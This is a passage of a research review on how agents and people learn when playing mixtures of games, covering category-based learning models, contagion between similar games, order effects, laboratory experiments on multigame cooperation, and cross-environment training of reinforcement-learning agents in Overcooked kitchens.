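Bednar and Page studied six games. Besides the three in the table, they used a mirror image of the picking game, in which the man defers, and a self-interest game, in which mutual defection is best for everyone. The sixth, called Knife Edge, gives the same average payoff for mutual cooperation as for taking turns. Two-state agents have an equilibrium with the highest possible joint payoff in nine of the fifteen pairs of games. The other six pairs each combine one of the deference games with the Prisoner's Dilemma, the harvesting game or Knife Edge. Only five of the twenty sets of three games allow efficient play with two states.

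Three states are enough for each of the fifteen pairs of games, but not for every set of three games. Agents that play the harvesting game and both deference games need four states: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and two for taking turns. Bednar and Page say that three states are also too few when the Prisoner's Dilemma or Knife Edge replaces the harvesting game. That appears to be a mistake, since agents can play all three games with the two states of grim trigger and one that always cooperates.

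The games in this model are linked by more than memory. Two-state agents can play Knife Edge either way, whether it is paired with the Prisoner's Dilemma or with the harvesting game. Yet they cooperated in both games in 35 per cent of runs with the Prisoner's Dilemma, and never cooperated steadily in Knife Edge when the other game was harvesting. Bednar and Page suggest that the agents reused machines they already had, because a single mutation in the starting state may make a machine that works in one game work in the next. This is equilibrium selection, and it could also happen in agents with plenty of memory.

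The proportions of the mixture mattered too. In one simulation the agents played ten games, five of them Prisoner's Dilemmas and one a self-interest game. In over 70 per cent of runs, they cooperated more than 70 per cent of the time. When Bednar and Page replaced two of the dilemmas with self-interest games, the agents cooperated more than half the time in only 3 of 50 runs, and in over 60 per cent of runs they did not cooperate at all. The remaining Prisoner's Dilemmas had not changed, and the agents could still tell them from the other games.

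### Learners that choose their own categories

Other models let agents sort games into categories and use one rule for each category. In Samuelson (2001), *Analogies, adaptation, and anomalies*, agents have a stock of models, or analogies, and weigh the gain from more sophisticated decisions against the demands on their limited reasoning. They treat an interaction separately if it is important enough and different enough from the rest. In one application, to bargaining, agents may reduce the reasoning they need by treating the ultimatum game, in which one player makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, like longer negotiations.

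*Learning Across Games* (Mengel 2008) reached a similar result with reinforcement learners that choose both their moves and their categories, with a small penalty for each extra category. Suppose half of all games are ultimatum games and half are long negotiations with a discount factor of 0.9. In one stable outcome, the learners treat the two alike, so in both games the first player demands about 69 per cent of the pie and the second refuses any offer below 31 per cent. Standard theory, applied to each game separately, predicts that the first player will demand about 53 per cent of the pie in the long negotiation and almost all of it in the ultimatum game.

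Such categories cannot sustain cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma if the payoff penalty for using finer ones is small enough. Mengel proved that when the penalty is small, play at every stable outcome is close to an equilibrium of each game, even if the learners do not separate the games. In the equal mixture of the Prisoner's Dilemma and the helpful game, an agent with a cooperative partner gains 2 by defecting in the dilemma, which comes up half the time, for an average gain of 1 per game. It will therefore keep the games together only if the penalty for separating them is more than 1 per game.

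If the dilemma is rare, a much smaller cost is enough. Mengel's example is the traveller's dilemma, in which two people claim between $180 and $300 for identical lost luggage. The airline pays both the lower claim and transfers an amount R from the higher claimant to the lower. With R = 0, nobody loses by claiming $300. With R = 5, a traveller who claims $299 against $300 receives $304, a gain of $4. Each therefore has a reason to undercut the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to claim $180. But if $4 times the frequency of the R = 5 game is less than the cost of another category, and that cost is not too high, learners can put it in the same category as the R = 0 game and claim $300 in both. They still separate a third version with R = 180, where undercutting gains far more. In a one-shot experiment that Mengel cites, people mostly made the same claims as these learners.

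Learners separate games based on the moves the games require, and only indirectly on how similar the payoffs are. Mengel found that when costs are small, learners keep all games apart at every stable outcome exactly when no two games share an equilibrium move. They also never keep more categories than they have moves. Agents that can only cooperate or defect in one-shot games therefore end up with at most two categories, however many games the mixture contains.

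### When grouping breaks a good equilibrium

In a strict equilibrium, any player who changes strategy while the others keep theirs does worse. Under Mengel's learning rule, such equilibria are always stable when there is only one game, but they can be unstable when there are several, even if the penalty for using an extra category is almost zero.

Suppose two players each choose left or right. In one game, both get 2 if their choices match and 1 if they differ. In another, both get 2 if they differ and 1 if they match. In the third, one player gets 2 for matching and the other gets 2 for differing, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. Both moves are then equally good, so a player can reuse a rule from another game without loss and avoid the effort of keeping a separate category. Mengel showed that if each of the first two games makes up less than half the mixture, the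 only stable outcome is for both players to treat all three games as one and choose at random. They then average 1.5 in the first two games, where they could have had 2. This holds even when the third game is only 2 per cent of the mixture and the other two are 49 per cent each.

Grouping games can also remove a bad equilibrium. In another of Mengel's examples, the main game has a strict equilibrium that gives each player 2 and a better one that gives them 8 and 6. The moves of the bad equilibrium are also good replies in a second game, so players who use them are drawn towards treating the two games as one. If the main game makes up more than about 54 per cent of the mixture and keeping separate categories takes little effort, the bad equilibrium is unstable, and the players end up keeping the games apart and playing the better equilibrium. An experimenter who looked only at the trained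 agents would see two separate rules and might conclude that the games had not affected each other. *Learning across games* (Mengel, 2012), the published version, stresses that strict equilibria can become unstable even if players end up distinguishing every game.

### Shared expectations

In Philippe Jehiel's idea of analogy-based expectations, which Mengel compares with the learning model, players use categories to predict what a partner will do. They know which game they are in and can choose a different move in each, but they expect a partner to play every game in a category the way the partner plays on average across that category. The table gives one player's payoffs in two equally common games. The partner chooses a in the first game and b in the second, so a player who puts both games in one category expects a and b to be equally likely in either game.

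| Game and own move | Partner plays a | Partner plays b | Expected, if a and b seem equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game, high | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| First game, low | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Second game, high | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Second game, low | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

The player chooses low in the first game and high in the second and gets 4 each time. The partner, who unlike the player separates the games, has no better reply. This is not an equilibrium in the usual sense, because a player with correct expectations would make the opposite choice in each game and get 5 each time.

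That gain would not last, because the partner has other moves, not shown in the table, that become the best replies once the player switches. Play in both games then moves to the ordinary equilibria, in which the player gets only 2. Mengel notes that learners who adjust their categories to past payoffs will switch anyway, although a player who could foresee the result might prefer to keep the coarse expectations. In this example the partner gains from the change, so the coarse expectations had helped the player and hurt the partner.

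### How a move spreads from game to game

Agents may not need categories if they learn from similar games. In *Contagion through learning* (Steiner and Stewart, 2008), two players decide in every round whether to invest. Investing pays x if the partner also invests and x − 1 if not, while staying out always pays 0. If x is above 1, investing is better whatever the partner does, and if x is below 0, staying out is always better. Between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, one where both invest and one where neither does. The value of x changes at random every round and never repeats exactly, so the players use earlier rounds with nearly the same x to estimate the payoff from investing.

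Suppose the players have learned to invest above some cut-off k and to stay out below it. At k, the partner invested in about half of the similar earlier rounds, so investing seems to be worth k − ½. If k is above ½, investing seems better than staying out, so the players begin to invest slightly below k and the cut-off falls. Staying out spreads upwards in the same way from the games with the lowest x. The two processes meet at ½, so in the long run the players invest above ½ and stay out below it, whatever they did at first. By contrast, two players who repeated a single game with x = 0.6 and began by staying out would never start to invest.

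The mixture therefore helps when x is between ½ and 1 and harms when x is between 0 and ½, where both players would still be better off if both invested. The Stag Hunt from the discussion of starting points, where stag yields 4 or 0 and hare yields 3, is the game with x = ¼ on a different payoff scale. Learners that began by hunting stag 80 per cent of the time reached the good equilibrium when they trained on that game alone, but in Steiner and Stewart's mixture they would eventually hunt hare.

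A designer could move the cut-off, which equals the weight that players give to earlier games with a lower x. If 70 per cent of the weight falls on games with a higher x, the cut-off drops from ½ to 0.3. Leaving out the games with x below 0 should also help, since there would then be no game in which players are sure to stay out. Steiner and Stewart assume that both extremes are present, but by their argument, players who start by investing in every game could go on doing so without the games below 0. None of this produces cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because contagion only selects among equilibria that the games already have.

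### Why the order of games can matter

A designer may also introduce games in stages instead of all at once. Bednar and Page (2018) modelled this in *When Order Affects Performance*. When a new game arrives, a share s of the population starts with whatever it learned to do in the most similar earlier game. The rest start with the move from the best equilibrium. Everyone then learns to use whichever move has the higher payoff against that initial population.

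Take a game in which two people get 16 − t each if both keep an old method, t each if both adopt a new one, and 4 each if they choose differently. Let s be ¾. If the first game has t = 7, people rightly keep the old method. If a game with t = 9 follows, the new method would be better for everyone, but three-quarters of the population start with the old one. The old method then gives an average of 6.25 and the new one 5.25, so people keep the old one. In the reverse order, people adopt the new method in both games, and in the game with t = 7 they get 7 each instead of 9.

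Bednar and Page also examine a family of Stag Hunts in which a player who trusts gets t if the other player also trusts and 2 otherwise. A player who plays safe gets 16 − t if the other also plays safe and 4 otherwise. Suppose a society starts with t = 7, where playing safe is best, and later meets games with t = 9, 10, 11 and 14, where mutual trust is best. If these games arrive in rising order, people play safe in the first three because each resembles the one before, and at t = 11 they get 5 each instead of 11. Only the order 14, 11, 10, 9 leads to mutual trust in all four games. At t = 14 the reward for mutual trust is large enough that people start trusting despite their old habit, and they then keep trusting in the less favourable games.

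So a gradual approach works from only one direction. Putting all the games with strong incentives for one behaviour first is not enough either. If a population needs to keep two behaviours, Bednar and Page recommend introducing clear cases of both early on, before agents come to use one of them in all the games in between.

Harsh punishment discourages people from trying a new behaviour, because those who try it while most others keep the old one will often trigger punishment. When s is ¾, the new behaviour takes hold only if its payoff exceeds the old one's by more than twice the gap between the old payoff and the payoff under punishment. If the old payoff is 1 and the payoff under punishment is 0, the new payoff must be more than 3. If the payoff under punishment is −2, the new payoff must be more than 7.

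The model assumes that part of the population starts every new game at the best equilibrium, and that everyone does so in the first game. Untrained reinforcement learners don't have this advantage, so a designer could not count on the first game going well.

### How far neural networks resemble these agents

Most modern agents are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. If one network plays several games, it uses the same weights for all of them, much as the games share states in an automaton. A change to the weights that improves play in one game can alter play in another. This comparison is an inference, because none of these models contains a neural network and Bednar and Page mention neural networks only as a possible next step.

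If a large network trained on games as small as Bednar and Page's cooperates less because of the other games in the mixture, a shortage of states is unlikely to be the reason. Four states are enough to play all six of their games efficiently: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and two that together play tit-for-tat. A network with just two on-off memory units can be in four states, and practical networks have far more memory than that. Games with rich visual scenes and many players might still strain a large network's capacity.

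Reuse and similarity are more plausible links. Training gradually adjusts what a network already does, so the network may adapt an existing strategy to a new game even when it has the capacity to learn a better one, as the simulated agents seem to have done in Knife Edge. Networks also tend to treat similar inputs alike. A large network can learn ten fixed, clearly labelled games separately, but if the payoffs vary continuously and rarely repeat, it has to extrapolate, and something like Steiner and Stewart's contagion becomes more likely. The cut-off need not be at ½, because a network may not give equal weight to games on either side.

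An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by training networks of several sizes on the same mixture until each stops improving. Carry-over caused by limited capacity should shrink as the networks grow, while carry-over from similarity should persist in large networks and weaken when each game has a clear label and comes up often.

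## Experiments with people who play several games

Economists have tested many of these ideas on people. In a typical experiment, each student plays randomly assigned games for money on linked computers for an hour or two. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in later behaviour most likely comes from the games and not from the people. Such short sessions cannot show whether the difference would last until the next day. They are also only indirect evidence about neural networks, because a person can read the payoff table before the first move and has a lifetime of experience with other games, whereas an untrained network learns only through many small adjustments to its weights.

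### A different game in each round

In *An experiment on learning in a multiple games environment*, Grimm and Mengel (2012) had people play something close to a mixture of games. In each of 100 rounds, participants played a game drawn at random from a set of either two or six. Play generally reached the unique equilibrium when the set had two games, but with six it generally did so only if participants received extensive summary information. Participants carried lessons from one game to another and learned to play strategically equivalent games in the same way.

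In the working-paper version, also titled *An Experiment on Learning in a Multiple Games Environment*, participants' choices always fitted one of two ways of grouping the games. Either they used one rule for several games, or they expected opponents to play each game the way those opponents played on average across games. Participants who chose equilibrium moves seemed to sort the games more finely. People who scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few simple sums with tempting wrong answers, chose equilibrium moves more often.

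So a mixture of only six games can change which behavior people settle on, as the models of coarse categories predict. But people who miss an equilibrium aren't necessarily cooperating. The summary information that helped people find the equilibrium here would presumably help them learn to defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

The form of the information players receive also matters. Huck, Jehiel and Rutter sometimes told players only how opponents had behaved on average across two games. *Behavioral Spillovers and Cognitive Load in Multiple Games* (Bednar, Chen and colleagues, 2010) reports that the results supported Jehiel's idea of analogy-based expectations.

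Another experiment fits the contagion model less well. In that model, learners end up choosing whichever action does better against a partner who picks at random. Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio gave people a series of Stag Hunts whose payoffs and action labels changed every round. Duffy and Fehr (2014) report in *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games* that people most often followed a different principle and played the equilibrium with the higher payoff. However, contagion is a long-run process, and a laboratory session may end before it gets far.

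### Two games side by side

Bednar and colleagues tested the automaton model's prediction that people reuse strategies across games. They had 212 students play at least 200 rounds of either one game with one partner or two different games at once, each with a different partner. After round 200, each further round had a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another.

In all four games, each player got 7 if both cooperated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector got 10 and the partner got 2, while mutual defection gave each player 4. In the two turn-taking games, pairs did better by alternating between cooperating and defecting, which gave each player an average of 9 in the strong version and 7.5 in the weak one. In the self-interest game, mutual defection gave each player 10 and was the best outcome for both.

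The table shows how pairs played the Prisoner's Dilemma, as a percentage of rounds. The cooperation rates for each pairing come from Bednar and Page's slide presentation *Modeling the Interaction between Culture and Institutional Performance*.

| Other game | Both cooperate | Take turns | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 15 | 18 |
| Self-interest | 42 | 5 | 46 |
| Strong turn-taking | 41 | 21 | 23 |
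| Weak turn-taking | 40 | 9 | 39 |

The choice of second game made almost no difference to how often pairs cooperated. It mainly affected what they did when they didn't cooperate. They mostly defected if the second game was the self-interest game, and often alternated if it was strong turn-taking. These contrasts are uncertain because each pairing had only six independent groups. The difference in mutual defection between the self-interest and strong turn-taking pairings had a p-value of 0.10, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about one time in ten. Cooperation fell from 56 per cent when the game was played alone to 41 per cent across all pairings, with a p-value of 0.17.

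Cooperation seemed to carry over from the Prisoner's Dilemma to the other games, but it brought players little benefit there. In weak turn-taking, pairs cooperated in 31 per cent of rounds when the second game was the Prisoner's Dilemma and in 11 per cent when it was strong turn-taking. Pairs who played weak turn-taking alone cooperated in 33 per cent, so the Prisoner's Dilemma had not raised cooperation above its usual level. In strong turn-taking, mutual cooperation rose from 5 to 15 per cent when the second game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, but pairs earned less by cooperating every round than by alternating. Their share of the available gains fell from 83 to 68 per cent.

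Bednar and colleagues propose that games with predictable outcomes influence how people play games with unpredictable ones. They measure predictability by entropy, which is 0 if every round ends the same way and 2 if all four outcomes are equally common. The self-interest game scored 0.02, the Prisoner's Dilemma and strong turn-taking 1.68, and weak turn-taking 1.98. Consistent with the proposal, people defected in over 99 per cent of self-interest rounds whatever else they were playing. But they also defected more in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it was paired with weak turn-taking, the least predictable game, than when it was paired with strong turn-taking. Bednar and colleagues suggest that people with a mentally demanding second game fall back on the simplest selfish move. That is plausible, but the two explanations together can account for extra defection whether the second game is easy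 or hard.

Other experiments that Bednar and colleagues describe suggest that, when choosing a mixture of games, it matters which game influences behavior in the other. Savikhin and Sheremeta had people play a competitive lottery alongside a public goods game, in which players pay into a fund that benefits the whole group. Cooperation in the public goods game reduced overbidding in the lottery, while the lottery did not affect contributions to the fund. But when Cason and Gangadharan combined a different public goods game with a competitive market, cooperation became less common.

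### Two dilemmas with one partner

Montez, Laferrière and colleagues (2021), in *Multigame contact and cooperation*, tested whether linked punishment, where a defection in one game ends cooperation in both, helps people cooperate. In their preregistered experiment, 436 students played an easy and a hard Prisoner's Dilemma in every round, either both with the same partner or each with a different one. In either game, players earned 135 points each for mutual cooperation and 60 for mutual defection. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 144 points in the easy game and 216 in the hard one.

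Participants were certain to play three rounds, and after that the games continued with a fixed probability, which serves as the discount factor. With these payoffs, players can sustain cooperation in the hard game alone if the probability is at least 0.52, and linking the games lowers this threshold to 0.38. The most informative condition therefore used 0.5. At that probability, players should have been able to sustain cooperation in the hard game if they had the same partner in both games, but not if they had a different partner in each.

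Average cooperation did not differ detectably between people with one partner and people with two at any of the three continuation probabilities tested (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9). Montez and colleagues then ran a second experiment with 128 new students, who saw the result of the hard game before choosing in the easy one. This should strengthen the threat of punishment, because punishment can begin within the same round. People with one partner now cooperated more in the hard game than people with two, but overall cooperation was still about the same, at 60 and 57 per cent. The table gives the percentage of outcomes in which both players cooperated, with a continuation probability of 0.5.

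| Mutual cooperation in | One partner, games together | Two partners, games together | One partner, hard game first | Two partners, hard game first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both games | 24 | 14 | 41 | 23 |
| Hard game only | 1 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| Easy game only | 17 | 26 | 7 | 29 |
| Neither game | 58 | 53 | 49 | 40 |

People who played both games with the same partner were more likely to cooperate in both or defect in both than people with a different partner for each game. They linked the games, as the theory allows, and pairs who started well cooperated in both. But linked punishment also destroyed cooperation in the easy game, where most pairs needed no help to cooperate. In the first experiment, when people had cooperated in both games and a partner then defected in one, those with one partner responded by defecting in both 25 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for those with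 two. Those with one partner also forgave more often, continuing to cooperate in both games 30 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent.

Montez and colleagues call it a conundrum that people keep linking the games when it hurts them. The earlier experiments they review, mostly on firms competing in several markets, also had mixed results. Five lend some support to the theory, one found no effect, and one found less cooperation. Only the one that found less cooperation used games with a random end.

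Because all these students played two games, the experiment could not show whether a second game changes cooperation in the first. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe, 2025) added the missing control group. In each of at least 20 rounds, its 316 students in Britain could give up 2 points so that a partner gained 4 points in one game or 3 in the other.

| Cooperation rate, per cent | One game only | Both games, same partner | Both games, different partners |
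|---|---|---|---|
| Partner receives 4 | 78.6 | 60.5 | 62.4 |
| Partner receives 3 | 70.3 | 54.0 | 52.2 |

Adding a second game reduced cooperation by 16 to 18 percentage points, whether people had the same partner in both games or different ones. Three of the four drops were statistically significant, and the fourth was just short of significance. In Rossetti and colleagues' basic simulations, by contrast, learners with a single partner cooperated more when they had two games. Again, people linked their games mainly when they played both with the same partner. In the more valuable game, they cooperated about 91 per cent of the time after that partner had cooperated in both games, but only 65 per cent if the partner had defected in the other one. With different partners, the corresponding figures were 86 and 84 per cent. Retaliation cannot fully explain the lower cooperation, because cooperation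 was already lower in the first round, when there was nothing to retaliate against.

Pairing a dilemma with a game in which cooperating is safer may not increase cooperation. In *Interplay of Cooperation and Coordination in Indefinitely Repeated Games*, Laferrière, Montez and colleagues (2025) had people play a Prisoner's Dilemma and a Stag Hunt in every round. Playing both games with the same partner could reduce cooperation in the first and coordination in the second, and it lowered payoffs. Many people punished a defection only in the game where it happened, which was too mild to deter it. Others occasionally punished across games, and cooperation broke down in both.

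### Success in one game as a precedent for the next

When people play games one after another, they have time to settle into the first before starting the second. In *Increasing Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemmas by Establishing a Precedent of Efficiency*, Camerer and Knez (2000) began with a weak-link game, in which each player picks a number from 1 to 7. Payoffs rise with the lowest number anyone picks, and a player who picks a higher number than that loses money. The best equilibrium is for everyone to choose 7, but a single cautious player who picks a lower number reduces everyone's payoff.

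Pairs then played five rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same seven numbers, where 7 was full cooperation and 1 full defection. Two players who both chose 7 got $2.10 each, two who chose 1 got $1.50 each, and a player who chose 1 against a 7 got $2.70. Among players who had coordinated efficiently in the weak-link game, 71 per cent chose 7. Only 15 per cent chose it when the dilemma came first, and 30 per cent at the start of a second run of the dilemma. The comparison with the second run matters because those pairs also knew each other by then.

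The 71 per cent figure covers only players who had already succeeded at coordinating, and they may have been more trusting from the start. But the effect largely disappeared when the strategies in the dilemma were numbered differently from those in the weak-link game, and the effect of trust should not depend on the numbering. Much of what carried over seems to have been a convention of choosing the number 7. An agent could learn a similar shortcut if the cooperative action always had the same label in training, so a held-out game should also use different labels.

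Precedents have carried over better between coordination games. Cason, Savikhin and Sheremeta used a median game, in which payoffs depended on the group's median choice, and a weak-link game, in which they depended on the lowest choice, which makes coordination harder. According to Bednar and colleagues, cooperation carried over from the median game to the weak-link game when people played them in that order, but not when they played both at once. Duffy and Fehr describe a similar result by Devetag, in which most groups that coordinated well in an easier game then reached the best equilibrium of a seven-choice game similar to the weak-link game.

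Duffy and Fehr tested whether a precedent set in a Stag Hunt could carry over to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and vice versa. In both games, players earned 20 each if both cooperated and 10 each if both defected, and a lone cooperator earned nothing. The games differed only in that a lone defector earned 10 or 15 in the Stag Hunt and 25 or 30 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The 140 students stayed in groups of ten and played against a random, anonymous member of their group in every round. They switched to the other game after about 30 rounds and later switched back.

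Groups often learned to cooperate in the Stag Hunt, but this never carried over to full cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Precedents of defection were not much stronger. A few groups that had settled on defection in one game kept defecting in the other, but most changed their behaviour when the payoffs changed. People's stated expectations of each other changed too. Making the two games more alike, with payoffs of 15 and 25 instead of 10 and 30, did not make cooperation carry over.

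This contradicts Camerer and Knez less than it seems to. Their pairs stayed together, so a player who had seen a partner choose 7 had some reason to expect cooperation from that person. In a group of anonymous strangers, a player cannot reward or punish anyone in particular. Full cooperation can still be an equilibrium, but only if a defection sets off further defections until the whole group has stopped cooperating, and groups of 6 and 14 in earlier experiments had rarely reached it. On this evidence, experience in an easier game helps when the good outcome of the next game is already attainable, but does little when the temptation to defect is strong and partners keep changing.

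### From repeated games to one-shot generosity

The experiments so far may mostly have changed what people expected of their partners. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand looked for a change that expectations could not explain. They first had 96 people in a university laboratory play about 50 rounds of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In one group, games lasted eight rounds on average, and defecting against a cooperator paid 5, compared with 4 for mutual cooperation. In the other group, games lasted barely more than one round on average, and defecting against a cooperator paid 6. The first group learned to cooperate and the second learned to defect.

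Everyone then played several one-shot games, including the dictator game, in which one player divides money with another who has no say. People from the cooperative group gave away 22.7 per cent of the money and people from the other group 9.5 per cent. Wealth does not explain the gap, because the researchers had adjusted the starting sums so that the cooperative group finished the first stage slightly poorer. A wish to repay earlier partners does not explain it either, because a gap also appeared in an online version with 237 Americans, where the recipients had not played the first stage. There the cooperative group gave 27.4 per cent and the other group 16.5 per cent.

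This looks like carry-over by habit, because a dictator gains nothing by sharing in any equilibrium. The effect was concentrated among the 65 people who got at least one answer wrong on the Cognitive Reflection Test, and was not statistically significant among the 31 with perfect scores. In a further experiment with 122 people, those from the cooperative group spent more of their own money to punish selfishness towards others, so more carried over than a tendency to repeat the same action.

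The two groups differed in both the length of their games and the temptation to defect, so the result does not isolate the effect of length. There was also no group that skipped the first stage, so it is unclear whether long games made people more generous or short ones made them meaner. This is a large gap for anyone hoping to train agents to cooperate, because they need long games to make players more generous.

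It is even less clear how long the habit lasts. Participants received no feedback between the one-shot decisions, so they could not learn that generosity cost them money. Peysakhovich and Rand point to two experiments, by Duffy and Ochs and by Fréchette and Yuksel, in which people first played dilemmas where cooperation was an equilibrium and then ones where it was not. In the second phase, cooperation fell quickly to almost nothing, as we would expect of a habit under further training. Other kinds of prior experience have had different effects. Cooper and Stockman found small changes that soon vanished, whereas Herz and Taubinsky found that experience of a competitive market caused a large and persistent fall in people's concern for fairness.

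Even a short-lived habit could have a lasting effect in a game with two equilibria, and Peysakhovich and Rand cite Brandts and Cooper's work on weak-link games as a demonstration. The dictator game has no second equilibrium, so the effect there would last only as long as the habit does.

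## Reinforcement learning across many shared-reward games

An agent can train for billions of steps, with a different game in every episode, which people in a laboratory session cannot do. Jha and colleagues trained agents this way on shared-reward games, so the agents only had to learn to work well with a partner.

Coordinating with an unfamiliar partner is hard. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of finding a training method whose agents learn separately but work well together the first time they meet. Researchers usually measure it by cross-play, which pairs agents from training runs that use the same method but different random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting weights and early exploration. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) treats cross-play as an easier substitute for tests with people, since a method whose agents coordinate poorly with each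 other is unlikely to do better with humans. If the partner is a person, or learned by a different method, researchers call the problem ad hoc teamwork.

Jha and colleagues train a single agent by self-play on a mixture of games, a method they call Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC). Population training, the more common method, varies the partner on a fixed map, so it needs a new set of partners for every map.

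### A grid with two goals

Jha and colleagues first tried the method on an open five-by-five grid. Two players start on opposite sides. They lose 1 point on every step and earn 3 on every step when they stand on different goal squares. On the basic map, both goals are equally far from both players, so it does not matter who takes which goal as long as they choose different ones.

An ideal pair loses 3 points during the three steps it needs to reach the goals, then gains 2 points on each of the remaining 97 steps, for a total of 191. Standing on the goals for all 100 steps would earn 200, so the ideal score is 0.955 of the maximum.

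Agents trained by plain self-play on the basic map alone often failed with a new partner, because separate runs had settled on different ways of assigning goals to players. Fictitious co-play (FCP), a form of population training, pairs an agent with self-play agents saved at different stages of their learning. FCP agents did better with new partners but failed once the goals or starting squares moved. The CEC agents trained with random starting squares and goals, but never on the basic map. With new partners, they scored 0.931 on that map, about 2.5 per cent below the ideal of 0.955, and 0.966 on 100 other new maps. The second score can exceed 0.955 because random starts sometimes put the players closer to the goals.

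In a harder version, the players could use either a green pair of goals or a pink pair. On the map that the other methods had trained on, CEC agents scored 0.404 with new partners, compared with 0.251 for FCP and 0.083 for plain self-play. CEC still did best, but it scored less than half of what it had in the easier version.

Jha and colleagues leave that fall for later work, but a plausible explanation is that training on many maps discourages only the rules that fail on some of them. "I take the upper goal" fails when the goals lie side by side, but "always go to green" works on every map. One run can therefore learn to prefer green and another pink, and training would not correct either preference.

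### The kitchens

The main experiment used a version of the cooking video game Overcooked that *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) created to study coordination. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, which gives both players 20 points. Earlier studies had used at most five hand-made layouts. In one layout, Counter Circuit, the cooks can walk round a central counter in either direction or pass onions across it.

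Jha and colleagues wrote a program that generates new kitchens. It starts with one of the five original layouts and removes everything except the walls. It then places an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving point on walls that a cook can reach, and adds more of these objects on any free wall. It puts the cooks on random floor squares, one on each side if a divider splits the kitchen, and rotates half of the kitchens by 90 degrees. If the objects are in exactly the same places as in one of the original layouts, the program starts again. It can produce about 1.16 × 10¹⁷ different kitchens, and the cooks can make soup in all of them.

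The researchers trained every method for 3 billion steps and ran each with six seeds. CEC agents trained on a stream of generated kitchens, while the other agents trained on a single original layout, using plain self-play, FCP or Efficient End-to-End Training (E3T). E3T had until then been the best method for single layouts. It is a form of self-play in which one partner acts partly at random and an extra network learns to predict the partner's actions.

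In cross-play on the five original layouts, CEC agents averaged 130.5 points, or between six and seven soups. Agents trained with the other methods all averaged less, although they had trained on the layout used in the test. On 100 other kitchens from the generator, the FCP and E3T agents scored zero.

The zeros are weak evidence about how well the agents cooperate with new partners, because an agent trained in only one kitchen would probably struggle in another even with a copy of itself. The five original layouts give a better comparison, because the single-layout agents had trained in those kitchens and only the partner was new. The CEC agents were also partly familiar with these layouts, since they had trained inside the same walls with the objects in different places.

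### What people preferred

Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people, half for Counter Circuit and half for a ring-shaped kitchen called Coordination Ring. Each person played 200 steps with each type of agent, in random order, and rated each agent on seven questions.

E3T agents earned the most reward with people. CEC agents earned almost as much, and clearly more than FCP agents. Yet people preferred the CEC agents, rating them the most adaptable, consistent and enjoyable, and the least frustrating. The CEC agents also bumped into people least often.

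E3T agents had trained in the test kitchen, which may explain part of their lead in reward, but probably not all of it, because CEC agents with extra training on that kitchen also scored lower than E3T. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that adapts to its partner will also go along with a partner's poor plan, whereas E3T may concentrate on the score. They attribute the CEC agents' lack of collisions to a general norm of keeping out of the partner's way. This explanation fits the ratings, but an agent that does less work also has fewer chances to collide, so the collision count is weak evidence on its own.

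### More training on one layout

The agents with extra training were copies of a CEC agent. Each copy trained for another 100 million steps on one original layout, only about 3 per cent of the original training, again in self-play and at a lower learning rate. The extra training considerably improved cross-play on that layout, but the copies averaged 41.7 points on the 100 new kitchens, clearly worse than ordinary CEC agents.

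During the broad training, a change to the network that helped in one kitchen but hurt in most others lowered the average score, so training discouraged it. When every episode takes place in the same kitchen, the network can start to rely on the exact position of a pot, and can overwrite weights it needed in other kitchens, without losing any reward.

Additional self-play on the practised layout also made agents from separate runs work better together there. By contrast, self-play from scratch on a single layout often produces agents that coordinate poorly with those from other runs. Broad training may have given all the runs similar starting points, from which they reached compatible conventions. No agent in a shared-reward game has a reason to abandon such a convention afterwards. But the extra training was short, and the agents may simply have become faster at cooking.

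### Why many maps help with new partners

Each agent sees the whole kitchen, so in principle it could learn a separate rule for each kitchen, and the mixture would then leave the equilibria unchanged. But there are 10¹⁷ kitchens, so an agent hardly ever sees the same one twice, and its network has to find rules that work in kitchens it has never seen.

An agent that learns a fixed route may work poorly with a partner that learned a different one. In Counter Circuit, Jha and colleagues found one self-play agent that had learned to circle clockwise, with the upper cook doing more of the work, and another that had learned to circle counterclockwise, with the lower cook doing more. These two agents struggled to play together, but a CEC agent could work with either. It moved about the kitchen more evenly and spent the most time near both pots, both onion piles, the plates and the serving point.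 An agent that can use either pot can do whichever job its partner leaves.

The agents also need memory to do this. When Jha and colleagues removed memory from the network, the agents could not reach a positive score even in the two-goal game. With memory, an agent can keep track of what its partner has been doing and respond during the episode.

Gessler and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for much of the benefit. They attribute most failures with new partners in Overcooked to unfamiliar situations rather than clashing conventions. A new partner moves a little differently, which puts the agent in a situation it never met in training, and the agent stops playing sensibly. To test this, they collected situations that arose when agents from different runs played together. They then started self-play episodes from those situations, on the same map, without training agents from different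 runs together. The table gives average scores for ten agents per layout.

| Layout | Self-play, usual starts | Cross-play, usual starts | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
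| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

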